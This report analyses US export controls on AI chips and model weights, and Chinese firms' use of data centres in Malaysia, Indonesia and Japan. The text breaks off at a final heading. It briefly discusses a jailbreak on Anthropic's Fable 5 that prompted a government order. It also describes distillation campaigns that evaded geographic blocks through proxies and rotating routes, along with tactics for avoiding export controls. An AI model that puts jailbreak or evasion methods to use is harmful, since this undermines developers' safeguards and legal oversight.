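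Singapore's company law could help to identify hidden Chinese owners. Companies must report to the registrar anyone who holds more than 25 per cent of the shares or votes, or has significant control in another way. Singapore's authorities can consult this register but the public cannot, so a server builder in Taiwan has to ask its customer and judge whether the answer is true. The threshold also misses smaller holdings, although US rules now require exporters to look for Chinese stakes of any size. If four Chinese shareholders each held 20 per cent of a company, it might not have to report any of them on the basis of shareholding alone.

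In October 2025 Vietnam issued Decree 259, a general system of trade controls on weapons-related and dual-use goods. The government drafted it while negotiating tariffs with Washington and trying to leave Group D:1, and a working control system is the best argument it can offer for removal. Like Malaysia's permit, the decree mainly covers goods that cross the border, so BIS still has to ask the operator of a computing cluster in Vietnam who is using it.

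None of these governments has an obvious interest in checking tenants for the US. A Chinese company that rents a data hall in Johor pays a Malaysian landlord and breaks no Malaysian law. BIS's warning about countries that tolerate evasion is meant to give governments a reason to check, by putting a whole country's access to chips at risk. But it could also discourage them from investigating, because any diversion they found would give BIS evidence against them.

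### How Singapore and China responded

Singapore responded within a day. Ang's *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (2026) reports that the country called itself "a trusted international business hub" and said it took its international reputation seriously. Xinhua's *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (2026) adds that the two responsible ministries had been talking to US authorities about the scope and implementation of the controls.

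The ministries neither objected to the rule nor endorsed it. This suits Singapore, which needs American chips and investment but does not want to tell Chinese companies that they are unwelcome. Talks about "implementation" may also help Singapore more than a protest would, since BIS can speed up or slow down licensing without changing the regulations.

China's Commerce Ministry was more openly hostile, warning on 17 November that China would take countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally on remote access to advanced computing, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). The threat had some weight because the two countries had extended the Affiliates Rule truce only a week earlier, and that truce runs out in January.

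The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that Washington released the rule just as Trump was leaving for a trip that included a meeting with President Xi. The timing may have been a coincidence, since the rule was long overdue, but the rule gave the two presidents something new to bargain over. It is also easy to soften because it is an interim rule with an open comment period. Data-centre companies therefore have to plan for the possibility that the two governments could relax or tighten it in a trade deal.

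China can also put pressure on the operators. Under its 2021 Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, a Chinese company can sue firms that carry out another country's discriminatory measures against it. A Malaysian operator that expels a Chinese tenant to satisfy BIS could therefore face a claim in a Chinese court. Such a claim would matter mainly to operators that have assets in China or belong to a group that does business there.

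### Data-centre companies, suppliers and lenders

Southeast Asia's data-centre industry grew by serving both American and Chinese companies. Wen (2026) reports in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* that technology companies from both countries have pledged billions of dollars in investment, partly because of the region's professed neutrality. Garekar (2026) writes in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that the US crackdown could "snuff out" the boom.

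That is possible but probably too strong a claim for the region as a whole. American companies can keep building without country licences, and ordinary data centres that store files or run websites do not need controlled chips. The companies most at risk are local and third-country operators that borrowed to build AI clusters for Chinese tenants. They need a licence for new chips and another to serve a large tenant, and BIS could refuse either.

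Suppliers can delay orders even when BIS has not refused a licence. Nvidia has reportedly paused shipments in response to the tighter controls. A pause makes sense while a company does not know which orders need which licence, because one unlawful sale could cost it far more than a few weeks' delay. But a delay of that length can be serious for an operator with an empty data hall and interest to pay.

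Lenders' exposure depends on what they finance, and some finance data-centre buildings. DayOne, a Singapore company that was formerly the international arm of the Chinese data-centre company GDS, raised loans of about 15 billion ringgit ($3.5 billion) for its Malaysian business in 2025. A company like this mainly provides space, power and cooling, so the building remains useful if a Chinese tenant leaves. The lender's risk then depends on how long it takes to find another tenant at a similar rent.

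A loan secured on the chips themselves is riskier. Suppose the Johor operator has spent $35 million on a cluster of 1,000 H100s and borrowed $24.5 million of it over four years at 9 per cent interest. It must pay the bank about $7.6 million a year. It rents every chip to one Chinese tenant at $2 an hour and spends $5 million a year on space, power and staff. The prices are illustrative, but they show how much depends on the licence:

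| What happens | Rent per year | Left after running costs | Share of loan payment covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS grants the licence | $17.5 million | $12.5 million | 165% |
| The tenant cuts back to 757 chips, just below the threshold | $13.3 million | $8.3 million | 110% |
| The tenant leaves and local customers rent half the chips | $8.8 million | $3.8 million | 50% |

In the second case, the operator barely stays in business without a licence, and it can look for other customers for the remaining 243 chips. This is possible only because the cluster is small. An operator with 10,000 H100s would have to take more than 90% of them away from its Chinese tenants to get below the threshold.

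If the operator defaults, the bank will want to seize the servers and sell them. Before November it could have sold them to any Malaysian company without a Chinese parent. Now a sale within Malaysia needs a licence unless the buyer is American, and taking possession may itself count as a transfer to a new user. The bank would have fewer buyers and would wait perhaps 90 days or more for permission, while the servers lost value every month. Lenders will probably charge more, or refuse to count a Chinese tenant's contract as security until BIS has approved it.

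## Controls on model weights

A bank or a regulator can find a server in Johor, Malaysia, count its chips and seize it, but a tenant who trains a model on that server can send the model's weights to Shanghai as a file. US export rules contained a control on model weights, ECCN 4E091, from January 2025 until November 2026, but BIS never enforced it. The Commerce Department instead used a private letter to the developer when it restricted two American models in June 2026.

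### Why a file is harder to control than a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security explained why model weights are so valuable in the preamble to its AI Diffusion Rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). A model's design and supporting code are often public, or at least easier to reconstruct than the weights. A company that obtains the weights can skip the expensive step of training.

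Only a few factories can make advanced chips, and each chip can be in only one place. Shipping ten thousand of them creates invoices and customs records, and running them creates an electricity bill. Model weights, by contrast, are files that cost almost nothing to copy, and the owner may not notice because the original stays in place. A one-terabyte model takes about 13 minutes to send over a connection of ten gigabits per second. Customs officers cannot recognise model weights in an encrypted file, and nobody can recall the file after it has arrived.

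### What ECCN 4E091 covered

The entry covered the "parameters" (weights) of a model trained with 10^26 or more "operations" (the arithmetic steps of training), according to an article on JD Supra. This threshold was ten times the one at which European Union law presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

BIS excluded open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, so the control covered only the largest closed models. Published technology is generally outside the EAR, and BIS said the exclusion followed its usual practice.

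The threshold could also rise. BIS did not control a closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the most capable published model on widely used benchmarks. If matching that model took 3 × 10^26 operations, for example, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would be exempt, because a foreign buyer could download something better. Chinese developers publish many of their best models, so their releases could have narrowed the US control on American models.

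A company can also download a published model, train it further and keep the new weights private. Because these weights differ from the published ones, it was less clear whether the rule controlled them. According to the rule's text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a developer that was unsure could ask BIS to confirm that its model was below the moving threshold.

### Who could receive controlled weights

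BIS required a licence to send controlled weights anywhere in the world, with a presumption of denial if the recipient or its ultimate parent was headquartered outside the United States and 18 partner countries. This was stricter than the policy on chips. A Singaporean company, for example, could buy chips up to a limit but would normally be denied the weights of a leading model.

Companies from the partner countries could use a licence exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization. An Australian company could keep controlled weights in Australia or in its own Singapore data centre, but not in China, another D:5 country or Macau. The facility had to meet detailed security conditions:

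- **Building:** The data centre had to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest standard for commercial cloud services that hold its unclassified data. Server areas could have no windows.
- **Storage:** The weights had to be on devices that no other organisation used.
- **Staff:** Operators had to vet anyone with unescorted access, and to exclude people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of a D:5 country or Macau.
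- **Output:** Operators had to limit how fast data could leave through every interface that gave access to the weights. If someone could extract the weights in six months or less at that speed, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, well-defined interface.

Under the output condition, almost any public service would have needed the narrow interface. A terabyte over six months is about 63,000 bytes a second, a rate that a chatbot sending each user 400 characters a second reaches with about 160 simultaneous users.

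BIS wrote that it was imposing no new restrictions on using models through apps and application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program send requests to another. The rule therefore did not stop a user in Shanghai from sending questions to a model in Virginia, which would not give the user its weights.

### Weights trained abroad on American chips

A control on only American model weights would have missed the typical offshore case, in which a Chinese company trains its own model in Malaysia. BIS therefore wrote a foreign direct product rule for weights. Such rules can cover goods that a foreign factory makes with American equipment. The rule for weights treats the controlled chips and servers as the factory and the weights as its product.

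If a company in any country used those chips to produce closed weights above the threshold, the weights came under US export law. They stayed under it after further training or after "quantisation", which shrinks the file by storing each weight with fewer bits.

BIS also gave cloud companies a warning sign, known as red flag 28. A provider that helped train a controlled model for a customer from outside the partner countries had to consider that the customer might export the weights. It was supposed to ask the customer about this, and then either apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one. A provider that did neither risked a charge of aiding and abetting a violation. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* describes the warning as aimed at American providers serving the US subsidiaries of foreign companies, but BIS's wording has no such limit.

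### A 290-day training run in Johor

Suppose a company headquartered in Hangzhou rents 10,000 H100s in Johor through its Singapore subsidiary. It trains a closed model with 10^26 operations, using 16-bit numbers, and the chips achieve 40 per cent of their theoretical speed:

1. 10,000 chips × 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second = 9.9 × 10^18 operations per second.
2. 9.9 × 10^18 × 0.4 = about 4 × 10^18 operations per second in practice.
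3. 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^18) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 290 days.

At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $140 million. The company then sends the weights to Shanghai.

If BIS had enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, and no published model had been as capable, the subsidiary would have needed a licence to send the file. BIS would have reviewed the application with a presumption of denial. The requirement would have applied whether the company sent the file over the internet or had an engineer carry it on a drive, as some Chinese engineers reportedly have. The cloud operator in Johor would have had to ask about the company's plans.

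The company could have avoided the control in several ways. It could have stopped training a few days early, at 9.9 × 10^25 operations, with little effect on the model. It could have left the weights in Johor and let its staff in China use the model online. It could also have published the weights, because BIS stated that none of its conditions for approved data centres should prevent "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". Anyone in Shanghai could then have downloaded them lawfully. The weights would have had to be available to the public, since a download link for one company would still have been a transfer to that company. Publication would therefore have given the model to the company's competitors too.

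The requirements for this project depend on when it takes place. The table omits the controls on weapons and military-intelligence uses, which could apply at any time.

| Period | Sending the weights to Shanghai | Renting the 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Before January 2025 | No control specific to weights | No licence for the rental itself |
| January 2025 to 18 November 2026 | Licence required on paper from 15 May 2025, but never enforced | No licence for the rental itself |
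| Since 19 November 2026 | No control specific to weights | Licence for the chips in the data centre |

The control on weights therefore never had any practical effect. When BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026, it also removed ECCN 4E091, as Morrison Foerster confirms. The foreign direct product rule for weights depended on that classification, so it no longer covers anything.

The same project is now harder to carry out because of a rule on computing power rather than one on weights. Ten thousand H100s provide about 158 million TPP, 13 times the threshold for data centres with Chinese customers. BIS can count the servers and stop the project before training begins. If it grants the licence or never learns about the tenant, however, no rule written for weights applies to the trained model.

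### What still restricts weights

Whether the EAR applies to model weights now depends on where the weights came from. If a Chinese company trains its own model in Malaysia and the file contains no controlled American technology, the weights are probably outside the EAR, even though the chips used to train them remain under US law.

An American company's unpublished weights are probably still subject to the EAR as technology. Without a classification of their own, they fall into the catch-all category for unlisted items, which companies can send to most buyers in China without a licence. Companies still need a licence to send them to firms on the Entity List or for prohibited uses such as weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Under the published rules, an American developer could apparently license a closed model to a Hangzhou retailer that is not on the Entity List and send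 the retailer the weights.

In practice, no leading American developer is likely to try. The weights are its most valuable trade secret, and Commerce could react within hours by sending the developer an "is-informed" letter, which needs no public notice or new regulation. Commerce used such letters to restrict Nvidia's chip sales, and HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) notes that BIS has been using them more often.

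### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

Anthropic received such a letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, on 12 June 2026. It required a licence before the company exported, reexported or transferred two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including to any foreign national. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 pm and covered the company's own foreign employees. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane, says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it shut the models down for everyone, including Americans.

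The government was concerned about a "jailbreak", a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reports that Amazon researchers had found one that worked on Fable 5. Officials feared that users could use it to reach the model's full ability to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic replied that the demonstration had found only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. It said that recalling models by this standard would halt all new releases in the industry.

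Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

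ECCN 4E091 was still in the regulations at the time, but Commerce did not rely on it. Using it would have been awkward after officials had said the AI Diffusion Rule stifled innovation, and it would have covered less than the letter did. BIS had not restricted online use in that rule and had exempted the permanent foreign employees of American and partner-country companies. The letter covered those employees, and Mayer Brown reads it as covering online use as well.

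Commerce relaxed the restrictions in stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, which had been offline for 18 days. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy in Focus, says Anthropic had agreed to extra safeguards and argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable models remained available. Anthropic began gradually restoring Fable 5 on 1 July and had clearance to offer Mythos 5 to American organisations.

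### Whether answering a prompt is an export

The letter's treatment of online use conflicts with BIS's 2009 opinion that a cloud customer receives no controlled item. A person who uses Fable online sends a question and receives an answer, but does not receive the weights.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers whether Commerce could call access to Fable a "release" of technology to a foreign national. In 2016 BIS said that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The EAR also exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from the rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from object code, but BIS does not treat that possibility as a release.

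Commerce could argue that access to a model might give away some of its technology, because a foreign company can use the model's answers to train an imitation. This is a serious security concern, but the object-code comparison is a good legal answer to it. Commerce could also argue that some answers are themselves controlled technology, a theory the essay credits to the law professor Alan Rozenshtein. That theory would cover an answer that explains how to make a controlled item, but it would not justify a ban on every answer, since an answer such as a recipe contains no controlled technology.

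Writing in Lawfare, Rozenshtein was less dismissive of the order overall. He found "at least a facially plausible legal framework" for it, since the EAR cover intangible technology. The government's case is strong if a foreign national receives the weights, but much weaker if the person only asks the model questions.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which may leave the court with little reason to rule on that argument. A ruling would also matter for rented chips, because if remote use of a model counts as an export, BIS could argue that remote use of a chip does too. BIS would then have little need for the Remote Access Security Act. Mayer Brown takes the bill's existence as a sign that current law does not cover remote use of chips.

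### Licensing by letter

Commerce had often used is-informed letters for chips and chipmaking equipment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that these letters usually concerned sales to particular customers, often in China, and calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that no review was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

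Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary process for developers to work with the government before releasing powerful models. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that the letter amounted to the mandatory approval system the order had disclaimed. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the administration finalised the framework in early August but did not publish it, and calls the framework "voluntary" in name only.

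The description is partly fair, because a developer that has seen Commerce take a competitor's models offline in one evening has a strong reason to cooperate, whatever the order's terms. But in a normal licensing system, applicants know what they need to show. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers or whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

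The most important implication for Chinese companies is that Commerce could use a narrower letter, requiring a licence before an American developer serves any company headquartered in China, including its subsidiaries in Singapore. The developer could comply more easily than Anthropic could in June, because checking who owns a business customer is simpler than checking the nationality of millions of users. The legal question about online access would be the same.

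### Accounts and subsidiaries in third countries

Until Commerce does this, American developers' own terms of service are the main restriction on Chinese companies' use of American models. OpenAI does not offer its services in China, and in July 2024 it began blocking API traffic from there. A block by location stops a Chinese company's engineers from connecting directly from Beijing, but not from the company's office in Singapore.

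In September 2025, Anthropic changed its terms to bar companies that are more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places where it does not offer its products, such as China. A Singapore subsidiary wholly owned by a Hangzhou company therefore cannot be a customer, even if all its staff live in Singapore.

An ownership threshold of more than 50 per cent produces different results from the government's tests in some cases. It would not cover a joint venture owned half by a Chinese company and half by a Malaysian one. The suspended Affiliates Rule would restrict that venture if the Chinese owner were on the Entity List, because the rule applies from 50 per cent. It is unclear how the headquarters test would apply.

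Breaking a developer's terms is a breach of contract but not in itself an export offence. The developer can close the account and perhaps sue, but it has no power to inspect a customer's records. It often sees only an email address, a payment card and an IP address, and a reseller may hide even those.

### Distillation

Some Chinese developers want to train their models on American models' answers. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. The new model gains some of the strong model's abilities, even though the strong model's weights are not transferred. The technique is common, and companies often use it to make smaller versions of their own models.

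On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, says the companies have extracted billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, through millions of requests since at least late 2024. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about this.

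The companies reportedly used several routes at once. They sent requests directly to developers' APIs, through cloud companies that resell the models, and through services that combine many models and hide who is asking. A grey market of proxies called "transfer stations" helped them get around geographic bans. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams. If a developer blocked one route, the companies' software switched to another.

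ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that China dismissed the accusation. Anthropic separately attributed campaigns against its Claude models to seven Chinese laboratories, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). The article adds that none of these disclosures measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole.

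The agencies call distillation the "core" of the companies' development strategy, but the volume of copied text alone does not prove this. Ten billion tokens of copied answers would be less than 0.1 per cent of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek reported training its V3 model. Even so, a small amount of copied material could save months of research, because a worked solution to a hard problem can improve a model far more than a random web page. A company would still need chips to train on it.

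Distillation also shows a limit of ECCN 4E091. A Chinese company that imitates another model trains its own weights. BIS could have controlled those weights only if the company had used enough operations on American chips to train them, regardless of whose model's answers it had learned from.

### The case for and against controlling weights

Supporters of controls on model weights can argue that it makes little sense to guard chips closely but leave their most valuable product unprotected. In the Johor example, sending a copy of the weights takes minutes and spares the recipient 290 days of computing on 10,000 chips. Anyone who has the weights of a closed American model can also remove its safeguards, and the developer can no longer monitor its use or switch it off.

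The control would also have affected few companies. BIS aimed it at the largest closed models and excluded published models and online use. The control's most useful feature may have been its security conditions, which would have made weights harder to steal even if thieves ignored export law.

The case for controlling weights is much weaker for models that Chinese companies train themselves. BIS would have had to learn that a file existed, establish how many operations were used to train the model, and prove that somebody had sent the file to China. The company could avoid the controls by publishing the weights, as many Chinese developers already do. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, notes that developers lose control once weights are public, and argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Computing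 power is the obvious candidate, because a company needs it to train a model before it can publish the weights.

The number of operations was also a poor guide to which models matter. A common estimate multiplies a model's active weights by its training tokens and by six. For DeepSeek V3, this gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is one thirtieth of the 4E091 threshold, yet V3 competed with leading American models when it came out. A lower threshold would have covered many more companies and universities but still exempted V3, because DeepSeek published its weights.

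The controls would also have burdened American companies and their customers. Developers often want to keep copies of a model near their users so that it responds quickly, and the security conditions would have made this expensive. A bank in Singapore that wanted to run a leading closed model on its own machines would probably have had to choose one with published weights instead, perhaps from China.

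A control on weights may also face a constitutional challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections regardless. The exclusion for published weights reduced this legal risk but also created the largest gap in the control.

A control on weights is therefore easiest to defend as a security requirement for the few developers with the most capable closed models. For Chinese training runs abroad, BIS has more to gain from licensing the data centre. It could grant the licence on condition that the tenant keeps the finished weights out of China. The operator would have to put this in the tenant's contract, and would struggle to notice a breach because its customers transfer large files every day.

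## Known cases of Chinese firms using data centres abroad

Until November 2026, neither a data centre nor its tenant had to tell BIS about an ordinary rental, so there is no official list of Chinese companies that trained models on American chips abroad. The known deals became public mainly because people involved described them to journalists. A few data-centre companies are also publicly traded and must tell investors how much they depend on one customer. In the cases below, the chips stayed outside China and no court has found a breach of US law.

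### Sixty hard drives in four suitcases

In early March 2025, four engineers from a Chinese AI developer flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The developer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre. Huang and Lin (2025), in *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs*, report that the drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips for training a model. The engineers later returned to China with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's weights.

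The company flew the data out because it thought an internet transfer could take months. This is plausible, since 80 terabytes takes 74 days to send at 100 megabits per second. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* gives a total of 4.8 petabytes by assuming 80 terabytes on each drive, more than any hard drive then on sale could hold.

Engineers in China had spent more than eight weeks preparing the data and the training program, because they expected that major changes would be hard to make once the data was abroad. They split the drives between four suitcases to avoid suspicion at Malaysian customs. On a trip the year before, they had packed all the drives in one piece of luggage.

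The company started using the data centre in July 2024, renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. Late that year, as Nvidia and its sellers began to audit end users more strictly, it switched to a Malaysian entity at the data centre's request. The companies thought this might attract less scrutiny. The new entity, in Kuala Lumpur, had three Malaysian directors and an offshore holding company as its parent. Huang and Lin found these details in a company register, which doesn't reveal who is behind the offshore parent.

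The rental itself needed no licence under the rules in force in March 2025, and BIS did not issue its policy on training models for weapons or military intelligence until May. That policy required a licence only for those uses, although Huang and Lin describe it as a warning against letting customers train Chinese AI models. Companies did not yet have to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights, and the model was almost certainly too small to be covered. Even if every server held eight H100s, the cluster would have needed more than three years to reach the rule's threshold of 10^26 operations.

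The change of name is more troubling than the rental. If the data centre had presented the Malaysian entity to a supplier as an independent local customer to get more servers, it could have broken US rules on false statements. There is no public evidence that it did. Huang and Lin note that the layers of intermediaries in such deals make it hard to tell whether anyone has broken the rules.

Malaysia's government said in June 2025 that it was checking the story, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). A month later it introduced a permit requirement for AI chips leaving the country, but engineers can still take model weights out on a drive without a permit.

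### INF Tech's servers in Jakarta

INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, develops AI for finance and health care. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had gained access to Blackwell chips at Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecommunications company. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, the chips went from Nvidia to Aivres, a Californian server builder, and then to Indosat, which paid about $100 million for 32 GB200 racks of 72 chips each, or 2,304 chips in total. The racks were in Jakarta by October 2025.

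Aivres found a customer for the servers, the start-up INF Tech, and Indosat bought them once INF Tech had signed the contract. INF Tech's founder, Qi Yuan, is a Chinese-born American citizen who also heads the AI institute at Fudan University in Shanghai. People from the university reportedly took part in the negotiations, but only INF Tech signed.

INF Tech told the Journal that it does no military research and complies with US export controls. Indosat's chief executive, Vikram Sinha, said that all foreign customers are subject to the same regulation, whether American or Chinese. Nvidia said its compliance team had cleared its partners before they received shipments.

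Lawyers considered the arrangement legal, and the rules at the time support that view. Indonesia was not among the countries covered by the older rules, BIS was not enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, and INF Tech was renting the chips. BIS could argue that the chips were "for" INF Tech from the start, since Indosat ordered them intending to rent them to INF Tech, but BIS's own May 2025 policy weakens that argument.

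Indosat's controlling shareholder is a joint venture between Ooredoo, from Qatar, and CK Hutchison, from Hong Kong, and US rules treat Hong Kong as part of China. BIS has never settled whether a company can have two ultimate parents. If it can, Indosat itself might have counted as Chinese and needed a licence to buy the racks.

PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation* adds that Inspur, a Chinese company on the US blacklist since 2023, owns a third of Aivres's parent company. That stake would not have restricted Aivres even under the Affiliates Rule, which was in force that October and had a 50 per cent threshold. The racks stayed in Jakarta, although PC Gamer writes that the chips "made their way to China".

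Under the AI Diffusion Rule, Aivres would have needed a licence for the deal, because the racks provide at least 83 million TPP, three times the rule's annual limit for small orders. Tom's Hardware says the rule would have prevented the deal, but BIS could have approved the racks within Indonesia's national allocation. Thea Kendler, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department under President Biden, told Huang and Lin that conditions on foreign buyers could have included a ban on Chinese access. Indosat might therefore have got its servers without being able to rent them to INF Tech.

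The reporting gives many details about the sale but few about what INF Tech did with the chips. The Journal's summary, reproduced in The Wire China's *The Daily Roundup* (2025), described the chips as "ready to help" the Shanghai company. This is evidence that INF Tech had access to the chips, but it reveals little about whether the company had trained anything.

### Tencent and Datasection

Datasection, a Tokyo-listed company, sold data analysis and marketing services until it moved into AI computing. It owns Nvidia B200 chips in a data centre near Osaka and rents them to Tencent, according to a Financial Times investigation summarised by Benzinga (2025). One large customer had signed contracts worth more than $1.2 billion for a significant portion of Datasection's 15,000 Blackwell chips, according to a passage from the investigation in Wccftech's *China Tencent gains access to NVIDIA Blackwell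 AI chips*. The newspaper's sources identified the customer as Tencent, which dealt with Datasection through a third party. The Financial Times called the strategy legal but "geopolitically fraught".

Barron's also identified Tencent, relying on a person who had learned of the connection through business dealings in Japan, according to Stocktwits' *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China’s Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service*. When asked about the connection, Datasection's chief executive, Norihiko Ishihara, replied, "I don't say yes; I don't say no," according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China’s Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service*. Nvidia said that winning such business was critical to American leadership in technology.

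Datasection's accounts support the Financial Times's report that the company serves a single very large customer through a third party. w.media's *Japan's Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions* (2026) reports that 30.5 billion of Datasection's 33.6 billion yen in revenue in the year to March 2026 came through one intermediary, a Tokyo company called NauNau Japan. Datasection describes the customer behind NauNau as one of the world's largest cloud providers but says it cannot name it because of confidentiality, and only anonymous sources connect that customer to Tencent.

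It is also unclear how many chips Tencent uses. Datasection was operating 20,180 chips in Japan, Australia and Thailand on 18 May 2026, by w.media's figures, but the same article says the Sydney site would start phased operations in July, so the total may include chips not yet in service. Datasection has continued to expand in Japan, where it has begun receiving servers with newer B300 chips, according to Telecompaper's *DataSection deploys Nvidia B300 GPU servers to Japan's first AI data centre*.

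A Japanese company could buy these chips for Japan or Australia without a licence and rent them to Tencent as a service. The AI Diffusion Rule would have made little difference to the purchase, because Japan and Australia were in its first tier, which had no caps. If BIS had enforced the rule, Chinese companies might have rented more chips in Japan and fewer in Indonesia.

### ByteDance and Alibaba in Southeast Asia

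The largest publicly known deal involves ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent. Reuters' *ByteDance Got Around Block on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) relays a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report that ByteDance was working with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company, to install about 500 Blackwell systems in Malaysia. The systems would contain roughly 36,000 chips and could cost more than $2.5 billion. Aolani was buying them from Aivres, which had also supplied Indosat.

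The story's opening line says ByteDance has been able to acquire 36,000 B300 chips, but the body describes B200s and a plan that might not go through. The numbers fit racks like those in Jakarta, since 500 racks of 72 chips make 36,000. They cover what the companies intended to install, not how many racks had arrived by the time BIS changed the rules.

In March 2026, Aolani could in practice buy the chips for Malaysia without a licence and rent them out, as long as it had no Chinese parent. Its position would be weaker if ByteDance paid for the cluster and ran the data hall with its own staff. The report identifies Aolani as the buyer and cites people familiar with the matter, who might not know the terms of the contract.

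*美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다…동남아 AIDC '대출 리스크' 부상* (황, 2026) cites a November 2025 Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance were among the Chinese companies training models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres. A later New York Times investigation identified Alibaba as the main customer of Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company at the centre of separate smuggling allegations. Neither account, as relayed, specifies which models Alibaba trained or how many chips it used.

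Alibaba also co-founded an AI laboratory linked to the Chinese military, where researchers worked on automating cyberattacks and simulating war games, according to the New York Times investigation summarised in *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia* (Faisal, 2026). This is relevant to BIS's May 2025 policy on weapons and military intelligence. The laboratory gave a data centre operator good reason to ask whether Alibaba's models in Southeast Asia had such a purpose, though it doesn't show that they did.

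### DayOne's largest customer

DayOne, the Singapore company that used to be part of GDS, applied in October 2026 to sell shares in New York. *字节撑起近七成生意，数据中心DayOne 赴美上市遇冷？* (郑, 2026) reports that, according to the company's filing, one customer provided 69.4 per cent of its revenue in 2025 and 69.2 per cent in the first half of 2026. The filing describes this customer as a technology company with a leading global short-video platform. The Information identified it as ByteDance.

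DayOne's second-largest customer, the American company Oracle, contributed about 15 per cent of revenue, according to 杨 (2026) in *数据中心建造商 DayOne 冲刺纳斯达克*. 황 cites Reuters figures showing that DayOne's two largest customers together provided 84.3 per cent of revenue in the first half of 2026. Oracle sells cloud services itself, so investors can't tell from its share of DayOne's revenue who uses the servers.

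A company that misleads investors in such a filing can face lawsuits and penalties, so these percentages are more reliable than an anonymous estimate. But they measure rent and don't show which chips are in use, because DayOne sells capacity by the megawatt and its customers install their own servers. 杨 reports that by September 2026 ByteDance had booked 838 megawatts in Malaysia, Thailand and Finland for its video and e-commerce businesses. At about 130 kilowatts for a 72-chip rack, that could power more than 400,000 Blackwell chips, but it could also power ordinary servers that store and deliver videos. Whether anyone needed a licence depends on which chips are in the racks and whether ByteDance owns or rents those chips.

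GDS's stake in DayOne has fallen to 19.4 per cent, slightly less than the stakes of Coatue, an American investment firm, and entities connected to the Asian investor Hillhouse. GDS is no longer a majority owner, so DayOne probably doesn't count as Chinese under the headquarters test unless GDS kept control in some other way. ByteDance's use of DayOne's data centres now matters more than DayOne's own status.

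### How much of the region's capacity serves Chinese companies

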